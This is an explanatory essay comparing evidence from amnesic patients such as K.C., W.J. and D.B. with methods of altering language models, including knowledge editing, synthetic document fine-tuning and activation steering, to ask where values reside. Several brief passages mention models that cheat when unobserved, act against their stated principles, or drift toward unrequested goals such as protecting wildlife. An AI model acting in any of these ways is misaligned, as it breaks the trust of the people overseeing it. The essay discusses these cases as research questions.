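# Which parts of a mind carry its values: evidence from amnesia and from editing language models

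## Kinds of memory, what counts as a value, and how minds and models are altered

Neuropsychologists, philosophers of mind and, more recently, AI researchers have asked which parts of a mind carry its values. A system's values are what it counts as better or worse, as distinct from what it believes to be true. A smoker may know a great deal about the harms of cigarettes and still want one, so what people want is partly independent of what they know. It is hard to tell how independent the two are by studying healthy people, because their memories, knowledge, feelings and wants all change together.

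Two kinds of case partly avoid the difficulty. Brain damage sometimes removes one ability from an adult and leaves others in place. In language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers can deliberately change a fact, a habit or a store of notes, then compare the altered model with an untouched copy.

### Patient K.C.

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers call K.C., is one of the most closely studied patients. In October 1981, aged 30, he was riding his motorcycle home from work in Ontario when it left the road. He was unconscious for about three days, and surgeons removed clotted blood from under the left side of his skull. After the accident, he never again recalled an event from his own life.

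Tulving, Schacter and colleagues (1988), in *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge*, tested K.C. in four sessions about five years after the accident. They first gathered his history from his parents, his brother and three friends from work, so that they could ask about events that had certainly happened. He remembered none of them, even with detailed prompting. He did not recall that another brother had drowned in 1975, or that he himself had broken his shoulder in a bar fight and then ridden his motorcycle two hours back to Toronto. Nor did he recall that a freight train carrying deadly chemicals had derailed near his home in 1979, forcing 240,000 people to stay away for a week.

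Yet he knew that he had worked at the plant, and he could name several colleagues and give the colour and make of the truck he drove there. The researchers read him 15 technical terms, such as "spiral mandrel" and "pneumatic tailstock". Eleven came from his old job, and four were decoys he could not have known. He found all 11 job terms familiar and adequately defined ten of them. His IQ was 94, within the normal range, and his short-term memory was good enough to play a hand of bridge.

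K.C. showed some of the knowledge only after repeated questioning. At first he did not recognise his own handwriting on an inspection report from 1980. By the third session, when the researchers asked who would have written such a report, he answered "I might have", because "these were the things I worked with". This was a sensible guess based on a fact about his job, and he did not remember filling in the form.

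K.C.'s brain damage was widespread. Tulving and colleagues described injuries mainly in the left frontal-parietal and right parieto-occipital regions. Later scans showed severe shrinkage of both hippocampi, the structures deep in the temporal lobes that people need to form and recall memories of events. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of an autopsy after K.C.'s death in 2014. His right hippocampus measured 295 cubic millimetres, 91% below the average of 3,321 in 22 healthy people of about the same age. His left measured 537, 83% below their average of 3,159.

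K.C.'s character changed after his accident, so he is not a clean example of character surviving memory loss. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, describe a former daredevil and roadie for rock bands who became calm, content and quiet, and who gave his new traits rather than his old ones when researchers asked what he was like. He also rarely started anything on his own initiative, which Tulving and colleagues class among the signs of frontal-lobe damage. The memory loss probably did not cause these changes.

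Even without those memories, K.C. had good manners, paid attention to other people, and held views on how best to live. He would also turn down a smaller sum of money now for a larger one later. This is puzzling because, if people worked out what they care about by recalling what had happened to them, he should have had very little to go by.

### Kinds of memory and the part of the hippocampus

In 1972, well before he met K.C., Tulving proposed a distinction between episodic memory, which is memory of particular events one has lived through, and semantic memory, which is general knowledge one holds without recalling when one learned it. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) gives the example of a child who hears in class that Paris is the capital of France. For a time the child can recall the room and the teacher's voice, but later remembers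 only the fact.

Semantic memory also includes facts about oneself. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) notes that patients with damage to both hippocampi still know their home address and the name of their school. But they lack a clear picture of any one moment from their past.

Episodic and semantic memory are both declarative: a person can bring their contents to mind and state them. Non-declarative memory is learning that shows in feelings, habits or skills and that a person cannot consciously recall. K.C., for example, could play the piano and chess without recalling any lesson or game. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) classes habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming as non-declarative. In priming, encountering something changes how a person later responds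 to it, whether or not they remember the encounter. Declarative memory relies on the hippocampus and nearby regions, while different forms of non-declarative memory rely on the amygdala, the striatum, the cerebellum and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Some likings may well belong to non-declarative memory. A chart in *Multiple Memory Systems* (Fortin, 2018), adapted from the memory researcher Larry Squire, puts emotional responses there, along with "shifts in judgments and preference". This makes it harder to draw conclusions about values from amnesia. A woman's liking for jazz, for example, could rest on her memory of a concert, on her knowledge that she is someone who likes jazz, or on a warm response to the sound that she developed over years of listening. An injury like K.C.'s removes only the memory of the concert. If she still likes jazz afterwards, her liking did not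 depend on that memory, but it may still depend on one of the other kinds.

Amnesia can also be anterograde, an inability to keep new memories after an injury, or retrograde, a loss of memories from before it. Henry Molaison (H.M.) had severe anterograde amnesia after surgeons removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. McCormick and colleagues recount that he could not learn who his carers were or the way to his bathroom. K.C. had both forms. He did no better than chance on a test that asks people to pick out words and faces they have just seen. With many repetitions he learned some computer vocabulary, though Gao and colleagues describe such learning in K.C. as generally inflexible, or inaccessible in new situations. His retrograde amnesia covered events from his whole life, but his loss of facts was mild and mostly affected recent ones. He did worse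 with famous names and words that had come into use in the five years before the accident than with older ones.

The hippocampus is a curved structure on each side of the brain. Researchers agree that people need it to form episodic memories, but disagree about how long those memories depend on it. On the standard consolidation model, networks in the neocortex gradually take over from the hippocampus, so old memories should survive damage to it. Multiple trace theory holds that recalling an event in detail always requires the hippocampus, and that after damage, people retain at most facts about the event. H.M. knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it took place or who came. K.C. lost his memories of childhood events as well as recent ones, which fits multiple trace theory better, although his brain damage was too widespread to settle the question.

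Recordings from single neurons suggest what the hippocampus contributes. Surgeons who implant electrodes to locate the source of a patient's seizures can also record individual cells, some of which fire for one person, whether the patient sees a photograph or reads or hears the name. Such a cell can start to fire for a second person once the patient associates the two. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as a sign that the hippocampus stores arbitrary links, such as who was in which café, while the neocortex stores the ordered categories of general knowledge.

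Hippocampal damage can impair imagination as well as memory of the past. McCormick and colleagues review studies in which patients could not vividly imagine their own future or even an invented scene. This may affect any choice that people make by picturing the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether the damage also harms general knowledge, or semantic memory. *Hippocampal contributions to semantic memory retrieval* describes findings in amnesic patients that range from preserved semantic memory to severe impairment. *Mental Scene and Memory Construction and the Hippocampus* describes much of this knowledge as stored in the neocortex, though the hippocampus may help to build new parts of it.

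Work on values also often discusses the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which is active when people weigh how much they want things. Three main two-way pathways connect it to the hippocampus, so an injury at one end can cut off the other. K.C. had small areas of lost tissue on the underside of both frontal lobes, which is one more reason to be cautious about attributing everything about him to his hippocampal damage.

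Researchers use cases like these to argue by dissociation. In a single dissociation, damage takes away one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case with the reverse pattern, which makes it hard to argue that the first ability was lost only because it was more fragile.

*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example of a double dissociation, in which damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. Memory shows a similar pattern. K.C. lost his memory for events but kept his knowledge of facts, while people with semantic dementia, a disease that wears away the front of the temporal lobes, lose the meanings of words and things but remember events relatively well. Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, because,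 as *Systemic neuropsychology* notes, distributed networks without separable parts can also produce one. It is safer to infer that a badly damaged region isn't critical to the abilities that remain. Gao and colleagues reason this way about K.C., whose hippocampi were so badly damaged that they were unlikely to be critical to anything he could still do.

### Values, preferences, dispositions and beliefs

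Researchers use words about wanting more loosely than words about memory, so two studies of "values" may have measured different things. This section distinguishes five notions.

A belief is what a person or model takes to be true. Researchers test beliefs with questions and, more rigorously, with tasks whose results depend on what the person or model believes. A value is what the person or model counts as better or worse. Researchers don't observe values directly, so every claim about a value is an inference from some combination of the other measures.

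A preference is a ranking of options, which can be measured through ratings or choices. Ratings, such as scoring how much you like a picture from one to ten, are quick to collect, but people use scales differently. Repeated choices take longer to collect but provide more information. Craver and colleagues report a test in which K.C. chose between a smaller sum immediately and $100 or $2,000 after a delay of up to ten years. The immediate sum at which a person switches from the later reward to the immediate one shows how much the later reward is worth to them now. Plotting these values across delays produces a curve, and K.C.'s curves fell well within the range of those from 18 healthy people.

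A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, so a single choice cannot establish one. For patients, the evidence comes largely from people who have known them for years. *Memory as Social Glue* relies on such reports, and on K.C.'s own, to describe a thrill-seeking extrovert who became tranquil and reserved. For language models, researchers instead run many test scenarios, such as tasks on which the model could cheat with little risk of discovery, and count how often it cheats.

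Self-description is what a person or model reports about itself, and it can be wrong or out of date. K.C., for example, underestimated his own age by about ten years. Most studies of self-knowledge in patients ask for judgements on set items rather than a free account because, as *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* explains, such tasks are easier to standardise. The answers are still self-descriptions. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure. Craver and colleagues checked this against his money choices, and the two agreed. Self-description and conduct can differ, however, and a gap between stated principles and actual conduct is one of the main things researchers look for in language models.

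Conduct is also imperfect evidence of values, because it depends on beliefs as much as on values. Suppose a person rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and getting wet at 3. If they believe the chance of rain is 20%, the expected loss from going out without the umbrella is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. That is less than 1, so they leave the umbrella at home. If they believe the chance is 70%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so they take it. Their behaviour changes because their belief about rain has changed, even though they dislike getting wet and carrying an umbrella as much as before.

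A change in values could have caused the same reversal. If the chance of rain stays at 20% but the loss from getting wet rises from 3 to 6, perhaps because the person has bought a suede coat, the expected loss becomes 1.2 and the person takes the umbrella. An observer who sees only that choice cannot tell whether the chance of rain or the loss from getting wet changed. Values can also change with no visible effect. If the loss from getting wet rises from 3 to 4, the expected loss at 20% is 0.8, and the person still leaves the umbrella at home.

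An experimenter can separate them by setting the belief and varying it step by step. Let *p* be the chance of rain and *c* be how bad the person finds getting wet, with carrying the umbrella still set at 1. The person takes the umbrella whenever *p* × *c* is greater than 1, so they switch when *p* passes 1/*c*, which is a chance of one in three if *c* is 3 and one in six if *c* is 6. An experimenter who states the chances outright and finds the switching point can therefore calculate *c*. Experiments on money choices with stated odds and delays use this principle. However, the method gives only how bad getting wet is relative to carrying the umbrella, and it assumes that the person believes the stated odds. That assumption may not hold for a patient with brain damage, and it is perhaps even less safe for a language model, which may treat the question as a test.

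K.C.'s lack of initiative is also easy to misinterpret. A man who never proposes an outing may have stopped enjoying outings, or he may enjoy them as much as ever but have lost the ability to start one. He would behave the same way at home in either case, so offering him an outing and watching what he does would be more informative than waiting for him to suggest one.

### Ways of altering a language model

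A language model is a large formula that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The weights are the fixed numbers inside the formula, many billions in the larger models. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, layer after layer, as it applies the weights to the context, and they last only while it is processing that context.

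The weights that let a language model name the capital of France may also affect whether it flatters its user, and no weight is labeled as fact, habit or value. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out what an alteration does.

During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text. Its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that follows. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Developers first do this with an enormous body of writing, then train the model to behave as an assistant, partly with other methods that reward good answers.

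Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty might collect a few thousand dialogues in which an assistant does so, and train the model on them. Training can change any weight if doing so lowers the loss, so it can also alter behavior the developer didn't mean to change. A careful study therefore tests for unintended changes as well as the intended one.

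Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a model. Suppose researchers want a model to place a certain museum in Vienna instead of Madrid. In one common approach, they find the layers that seem to supply the museum's location and calculate a small change to the weights there that makes the model answer "Vienna". They then check whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about other museums stay the same. They may also ask about something that follows from the edit, such as which language a visitor would hear in the street outside. If the model answers "Vienna" but still says the language is Spanish, the edit has changed the stated location without changing what the model infers from it.

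Synthetic document fine-tuning has the same aim as a calculated edit, but changes the weights through further training. A language model writes many documents, such as news reports, guidebook pages and forum threads, taking the museum's Viennese address for granted in all of them. Researchers then train the target model on these documents. The training data thus presents the claim in many settings and alongside its consequences, much as the original training data presented ordinary facts. The drawbacks are that this changes many more weights than a calculated edit does, and that the documents may teach the model something besides the claim, such as a tone.

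Researchers can also shift a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They record the activations while the model shows some trait, such as flattery, record them again while it does not, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. If *h* is the activations at some layer, the altered model continues from *h* + *αv*, where *α* is a number the researcher chooses. A positive *α* tends to strengthen the trait and a negative one to weaken it. Setting *α* to zero restores the original model, so the change, unlike brain surgery, can be completely undone.

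Changes to memory are the simplest to make. A plain chat model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, which writers often compare to anterograde amnesia. Products that do remember usually have a program that saves notes outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the context of later conversations. Someone can clear the memory by deleting the notes, or add a memory by writing a note about a real or invented event. Neither changes the weights. In this sense, a model's record of its past is more like a diary than like anything K.C. lost, because the model has to read an entry before the entry can affect it.

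Adding a note to what a model reads can change its answer without changing its values. Suppose a researcher adds a note that identifies the user as a nurse, and the model then answers a question about drug doses that it had previously refused. The model may be weighing harm and helpfulness exactly as before and have changed only its estimate of who is asking. To test this, the researcher can state the user's profession in the question itself, ask it with and without the note, and check whether the answers still differ.

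## The main views of where values sit

Researchers have located human values in at least four places. Psychologists who study amnesia often place them in kinds of memory other than episodic memory, such as feelings, habits and summaries of one's own traits. Many decision researchers doubt that people store a ranking of what they want, and think people work one out from memory when they have to choose. Neurologists who study frontal-lobe damage point to the circuits that compute how good or bad something is, and some AI researchers point to the web of concepts that people learn from their culture.

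An older philosophical tradition ties the whole self, and not only its values, to memory of one's past.

### Locke, Craver and the remembering self

The English philosopher John Locke argued that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. On his view, someone is the person who did a past deed if he is now conscious of it as his own, which most readers have taken to mean that he remembers it. Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. The resulting man would look like the cobbler but would be the same person as the prince, and would be accountable for what the prince had done. Locke cared about personal identity mainly because of its bearing on praise, blame and punishment.

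The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with a story about a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. As an officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction. Later defenders of Locke allowed chains of overlapping memories, which link the general to the boy through the officer. Such chains do not link K.C. to his earlier self, because he could not recall even the previous day. But some modern versions of the test, such as Derek Parfit's, also count lasting beliefs, intentions and traits as links, and K.C. had many of these.

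Carl Craver, the philosopher who led the study of K.C.'s attitudes to time and money, argues against the bolder claim that someone without episodic memory has no self or lives in a permanent present. He asks what such a person is supposed to lack, then checks whether K.C. lacked it. K.C. had some concern for his own future and a conception of what kind of person he was, two things a self might need. Locke's worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because K.C. could learn from other people that he had done something wrong but could not remember doing it.

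Even if Craver is right, that leaves open where K.C.'s values were.

### Separate systems

Klein and Gangi (2010), in *The multiplicity of self*, argue that the self is several systems that normally work together so smoothly they feel like one. They list seven systems, including memories of events, summaries of one's personality traits, facts about one's life and the sense of causing one's own actions. Brain damage can disable one of them and leave the rest intact.

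The trait summaries matter most here. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she is stubborn. She could recall occasions when she refused to give way and judge from those, or she could consult a stored summary, "I am fairly stubborn", which she built up over the years and no longer depends on any particular occasion. If she lost her episodic memory, only a summary would still be available. In the 1990s Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus therefore proposed amnesia as a test. If people store such summaries, a patient who recalls no events should still know what he is like.

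A critic could object that the patient still has memories of events and that they shape his answers unconsciously. Klein and Gangi reply that episodic memory is conscious by definition, but this definition only affects what we call the hidden influence. They argue more convincingly from several kinds of experiment, including priming, in which Klein and his colleagues looked for such an influence and found that people do not activate memories of particular occasions when they judge their own traits.

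A trait summary is only a belief about oneself. A woman who had lost hers might be as stubborn as ever without knowing it, so the separate-systems view must also explain what drives conduct, and non-declarative memory could be the answer. In *Remembering and Voting*, Coronel, Duff and colleagues (2012) favour a "multiple memory systems model" of political choice, based on a study of amnesic patients who voted for fictitious candidates. Jason Coronel explains in the American Journal of Political Science's *Voting without Remembering* (2014) that a voter may react warmly to a candidate's position, then forget the position but keep the warm feeling. Coronel thinks this matters well beyond amnesia, because fifty years of surveys show that much of the American public can recall little about where politicians stand.

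Coronel's explanation depends on political views the voter already holds, since those views are why she warms to the candidate. Her lingering feeling about the candidate does not explain where those views are stored.

### Construction

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews more than two decades of experiments in which people ranked the same options differently depending on how researchers asked. Economists have traditionally assumed that people have a complete ranking of their options and pick the highest. If so, the way a researcher asks should not change the ranking, just as the heavier of two stones is the same on a pan balance as on a sliding scale.

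Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. They offered players pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- a safer bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players split about evenly when they had to choose one, but they set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

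An experimenter can profit from this inconsistency by selling the player the long shot at its high price, swapping it for the safer bet, which the player prefers, and buying that back at its lower price. The player loses the difference between the two prices without playing either bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and tested 13 alternative explanations, including that people behave differently around psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

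In later experiments, most of the reversals came from people overpricing the long shot. Naming a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the dollars on offer, so people start from the big prize and adjust too little for the poor odds. When researchers replaced cash with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Slovic concludes that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than reading them off a "master list", and that the way they are asked affects the result. In a later book, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people doing this with whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

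Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and surgery. He reports that reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say that most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something and may develop stable ones with experience. The dispute is also partly about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* points out that if it just means "sensitive to context", all preferences are constructed.

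In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest that people construct their preferences from what they recall. A person choosing between three CDs searches memory with a series of questions, usually without noticing. Someone who has to pick one starts by looking for things to like about each, while someone who has to reject one starts by looking for faults. The order matters because recalling one set of considerations makes competing ones temporarily harder to recall. For example, a homeowner setting a price thinks of the garden before the damp, while a buyer thinks of the damp first. In Weber and Johnson's account, choices still have some stability because memory keeps past reactions and earlier preferences. They also allow that evolution has hardwired a few preferences.

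Their theory covers many kinds of memory, so it does not by itself imply that an amnesic patient will choose badly. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, make a more specific proposal that involves the hippocampus. They start from tasks in which people judge which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. The brain appears to add up small, noisy pieces of evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The person answers "right" when the running total *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … reaches *A* and "left" when it reaches −*A*, where each *e* is a piece of evidence, positive for right and negative for left. When the evidence is weak, the total takes longer to reach either threshold, so hard judgements are slow.

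People also take longer to choose between two snacks when they like them about equally. This is odd because the picture of a snack does not change while they look at it, so there seems to be no new evidence to add up. Shadlen and Shohamy hypothesize that the evidence comes from memory. In their account, the person recalls past experiences or imagines eating each snack, assigns a value to what comes to mind, adds it to the total, and repeats this until one snack is far enough ahead.

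If they are right, hippocampal damage should disturb even choices between familiar foods. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible effects. Patients might choose faster because they deliberate less, or more slowly because they keep searching for evidence they do not find. In the second case, the extra time would not improve their choices.

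### Evaluation circuits

On the evaluation-circuit view, values sit wherever the mind turns memories into judgements of better or worse. A person who remembers that a restaurant was noisy, for example, still has to judge how much noise matters.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known version of this view in *Descartes' Error* (1994). According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people learn from experience to associate bodily feelings with kinds of outcome. For example, a man considering lying to a friend feels some of the discomfort he felt after an earlier lie, which steers him away before he has reasoned through the consequences. Damasio thought the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was central to this process because it links knowledge of a situation to the bodily reaction it provokes. Someone without these reactions might still be able to list the advantages and drawbacks of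 lying, and to say that most people think it wrong, but this knowledge would have little effect on what he did.

This view gives a natural explanation of why people can know what is good without wanting it. It also covers social feelings such as shame and sympathy, which the experiments on bets and snacks mostly leave out.

Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, describe a value network made up of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in reward. They say it is unresolved where the network's signals come from, particularly for complex options. The hippocampus might send memories to the network, which then works out their value, or it might do some of the valuing itself. *The Interplay of Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex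 in Memory-Based Decision Making* argues for studying the two regions together. Fellows (2019), in *Remembering to choose the future*, writes that it is still unclear which regions make choices and what information they encode.

Saying that values "sit" in a circuit is also ambiguous, because the circuit may store the values or only use values stored elsewhere. For example, a shop till works out the bill but may look up the prices in a separate database. Breaking the till then stops the billing without changing the prices.

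### Values as learned concepts

Some AI researchers who draw on neuroscience think that most of the things people call values, such as fairness and loyalty, are concepts in a world model. A world model is an internal picture of how things are and what is likely to happen next. A brain or a language model can learn one by making predictions and correcting its errors.

On this account, a child comes to value fairness because the people around her constantly talk about it and judge one another by it. Her brain, which learns to predict what they will say and do, forms a concept of fairness that lies close to those of sharing and taking turns. Praise and blame then attach good feelings to the concept as well as to the acts that earned the praise. Later she can ask herself what would be fair and plan around the answer, even in a situation where nobody has ever rewarded her. With repetition this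 becomes a habit of thought, which may persist after she stops believing in the ideas behind it.

The account explains several facts that are puzzling if each person has a fixed inner ranking of values. People's values resemble those of the culture they grew up in, and a book or an argument can change them. People who agree on one political issue tend to agree on logically unrelated ones, perhaps because they hear those opinions mentioned together and a good feeling about one spreads to the others. People also act against their principles, which makes sense if hunger and other basic drives affect behaviour separately.

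On this view, the hippocampus has a smaller role. It stores the events of a person's life and helps her pursue long-term plans, but the concepts are in the cortex. If so, semantic dementia, which destroys concepts, should harm a person's values more than amnesia like K.C.'s.

The theory is speculative, since neuroscientists know little about how the brain represents moral concepts. Having a concept is also not enough for having a value, since a torturer may understand cruelty very well. The theory deals with this by adding a step in which the concept acquires good or bad feelings, and that step looks much like what an evaluation circuit does. Researchers still dispute how much of the difference between two people's values comes from their concepts and how much from the feelings attached to them.

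### Two views of language models

A similar disagreement exists about language models. On one view, a model's character is a component that researchers can change while leaving its knowledge in place. A model can continue a text in the voice of a doctor or a poisoner, using the same facts about arsenic for both. Training it as an assistant would then mostly select one character from the many it can already produce. Researchers who study persona directions start from a similar view when they try to strengthen or weaken a trait by changing a model's activations.

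On the other view, a model's goals follow from its beliefs. Ordinary planning already works this way to some extent. For example, if a model has the goal of helping a user and comes to believe that the user's files are about to disappear, it will adopt the goal of copying them, but only as a means of helping.

A model's beliefs about itself could function as goals. Suppose a model learns from many documents that assistants of its kind care about protecting wildlife. If it decides how to act partly by predicting what such an assistant would do, it may begin to protect wildlife, even when nobody asks and doing so serves none of its other aims. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, has raised a related concern that a model with lasting memory could reach new conclusions about its goals and carry them into its later work.

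People who hold these two views can agree that a new belief changes what a model does, but they disagree about whether some underlying part of the model stays fixed. If the character is a separate component, the model that learned about wildlife should either never have changed its priorities or return to its old ones once a user tells it that the documents were wrong about assistants. If goals follow from beliefs, its priorities will depend on how firmly it holds the new belief.

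### Where the predictions part

The loss of episodic memory helps distinguish the separate-systems view from the construction view, though less clearly than it first appears. Enkavi and colleagues treat each choice as a mixture of real preference and random error, and expect hippocampal damage to increase the share of error. A simplified version of their model shows how more error differs from a change in values. Let *d* be how much more a person likes apples than pears, and let the chance of choosing the apple be 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). If *d* is 2, the person picks the apple about 88% of the time. If damage halves the influence of the preference, so that *d* is in effect 1, the person picks the apple about 73% of the time, which is less consistent but still shows a preference for apples. If the damage instead reversed the preference and made *d* equal to −1, the person would pick the apple about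 27% of the time.

A patient could therefore keep the same tastes but choose less reliably, which would be consistent with both views. To tell the views apart, researchers need to measure which options a patient prefers separately from how consistently the patient chooses them, and to include pairs of options that the patient likes about equally.

The clearest test of Damasio's view is damage to evaluation circuits. On his view, this damage should change a person's character even if his memory of the past is intact. On the learned-concepts view, the same person should still understand his old principles and be able to state them, even if they no longer guide what he does.

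For language models, the views differ mainly in the side effects they imply. If character is a separate component, editing a fact should not change a model's priorities, and training its conduct should not change its factual beliefs. If goals follow from beliefs, a deep enough change in belief should also change choices that have no obvious connection to it.

The table applies each view to all five kinds of change. Its entries go beyond what the views' supporters have written, especially where they apply a theory of the brain to a language model. For a person, "a fact is edited" means the person comes to believe something new. For a model, "event memory is lost" means someone deletes its saved notes.

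| View | Event memory is lost | Evaluation circuits are damaged | A fact is edited | Conduct is trained | Lasting memory is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | Character and attitudes stay | Feelings about options change; knowledge of one's own traits may stay | Dispositions stay | Dispositions change; facts stay | Little change until repeated experience forms new habits or trait summaries |
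| Construction | Choices become less consistent, above all between close options | Choices become less consistent even with good recall | Choices that draw on the fact change | Choices change mainly in situations like those in training | Choices vary with whatever the system retrieves |
| Evaluation circuits | Wants stay; choices that need recall may suffer | Wants and social conduct change; memory stays | Means change; ends stay | Values change only if training reaches the part that evaluates | The same ends, pursued with more information |
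| Learned concepts | Values stay as long as concepts do | Stated principles stay but guide action less | Values change if the fact alters a concept that carries good or bad feelings | Change spreads to related concepts | Values drift if new experience reshapes the concepts |
| Models: character as a separate component | Character stays | No exact counterpart; suppressing a trait's activations changes character and spares knowledge | Character stays | Character changes; knowledge stays | Character stays unless the notes call up a different one |
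| Models: goals follow from beliefs | Goals that rested on the deleted notes disappear | No separate evaluator to damage | Goals that depend on the fact change | Goals change as far as training changes what the model believes it should do | Goals may drift as conclusions build up |

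## Traits, likings and political choices that survive amnesia

If the separate-systems view is right, people who lose their memory of events should keep their character and attitudes. Psychologists have studied this in patients for about forty years, and most of their results fit, but the studies measure different things. Suppose a man with amnesia says he is generous. He has kept a value if he still gives money away as readily as before his injury, but only a description of himself if he has turned stingy without noticing. If he warms to a nurse he first met last week, he has learned a new feeling, which is weak evidence about whether he kept his old ones.

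### Describing oneself without remembering what one did

In a 1993 study, Tulving twice asked K.C. which words on a list of traits described him. K.C.'s answers matched across the two sessions 78% of the time and matched his mother's answers about him 73% of the time. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, count this as evidence that people store summaries of their own traits. But K.C. might have described himself differently with his memory intact, and nobody could check because his amnesia was permanent.

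W.J., an 18-year-old student, made the check possible because she recovered. She fell and suffered a concussion at the start of her second term at college. Five days later, she could not remember a single event from the previous six or seven months, which covered her whole time there. She still knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and friends. Klein and colleagues read her 24 common words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked her to match each with a memory from the last six months. She produced none, while three healthy students found a memory for 96% of the words. Four weeks later her memory had returned. When the researchers let everyone choose memories from any period, 83% of hers came from the past year, compared with 77% of the other students'.

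During the amnesia and again after it, W.J. rated how well each of 80 trait words described her at college. Her two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. For two women with normal memory who rated themselves twice over the same interval, the correlation was 0.78. W.J.'s ratings during the amnesia also had a correlation of 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as in two other couples. She accepted 19 unflattering words, including "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight flattering ones, including "polite", so she was not simply choosing the flattering words.

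She could have been guessing from what she remembered of herself in high school, so Klein and colleagues also asked her to rate her high-school self while she was amnesic. Those ratings correlated at only 0.53 with the ratings of her college self that she gave after she recovered. The correlation was 0.74 when she rated her college self both times, so during the amnesia she probably knew something about how she had been at college in particular. But the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and guessing from her high-school self could have produced much of the agreement. Either way, W.J. kept a self-description, but the researchers did not test whether she also behaved as she had before the fall.

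A patient known as D.B. lost far more of his memory in November 1999, when he was in his late seventies. His heart stopped during a game of basketball and his brain was starved of oxygen. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides tested him two months later and found that he could not recall a single event from his life (*A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, 2002). He responded to six of the 24 cue words, but his family judged that he had pieced these answers together from unrelated fragments of his distant past. He had also forgotten many facts. He correctly answered 42% of factual questions about his own life, compared with 92% for two healthy people of about his age, and he said that explorers from Great Britain had discovered the Americas around 1812.

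D.B. nevertheless described himself about as well as the healthy pair did. He rated himself on 60 traits twice, a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the healthy pair. His ratings correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, compared with 0.62 for the healthy parents and their children. To see how much of this agreement came from what adult children say about any elderly parent, the researchers compared D.B.'s self-ratings with the other two children's ratings of their own parents. Those correlations averaged 0.30, so general opinions about parents explain some of the agreement, but his own daughter's ratings matched his much better.

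D.B. could not describe his daughter's traits as well as his own. His ratings of her had a correlation of only 0.23 with her ratings of herself, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. Klein and colleagues conclude that the mind has a special store for knowledge of one's own traits, which D.B.'s illness had spared. He may instead have worked out the answers about himself as he went along. To judge whether he was irritable, for example, he could imagine someone contradicting him and notice how he felt, but he could not check his daughter's feelings in this way.

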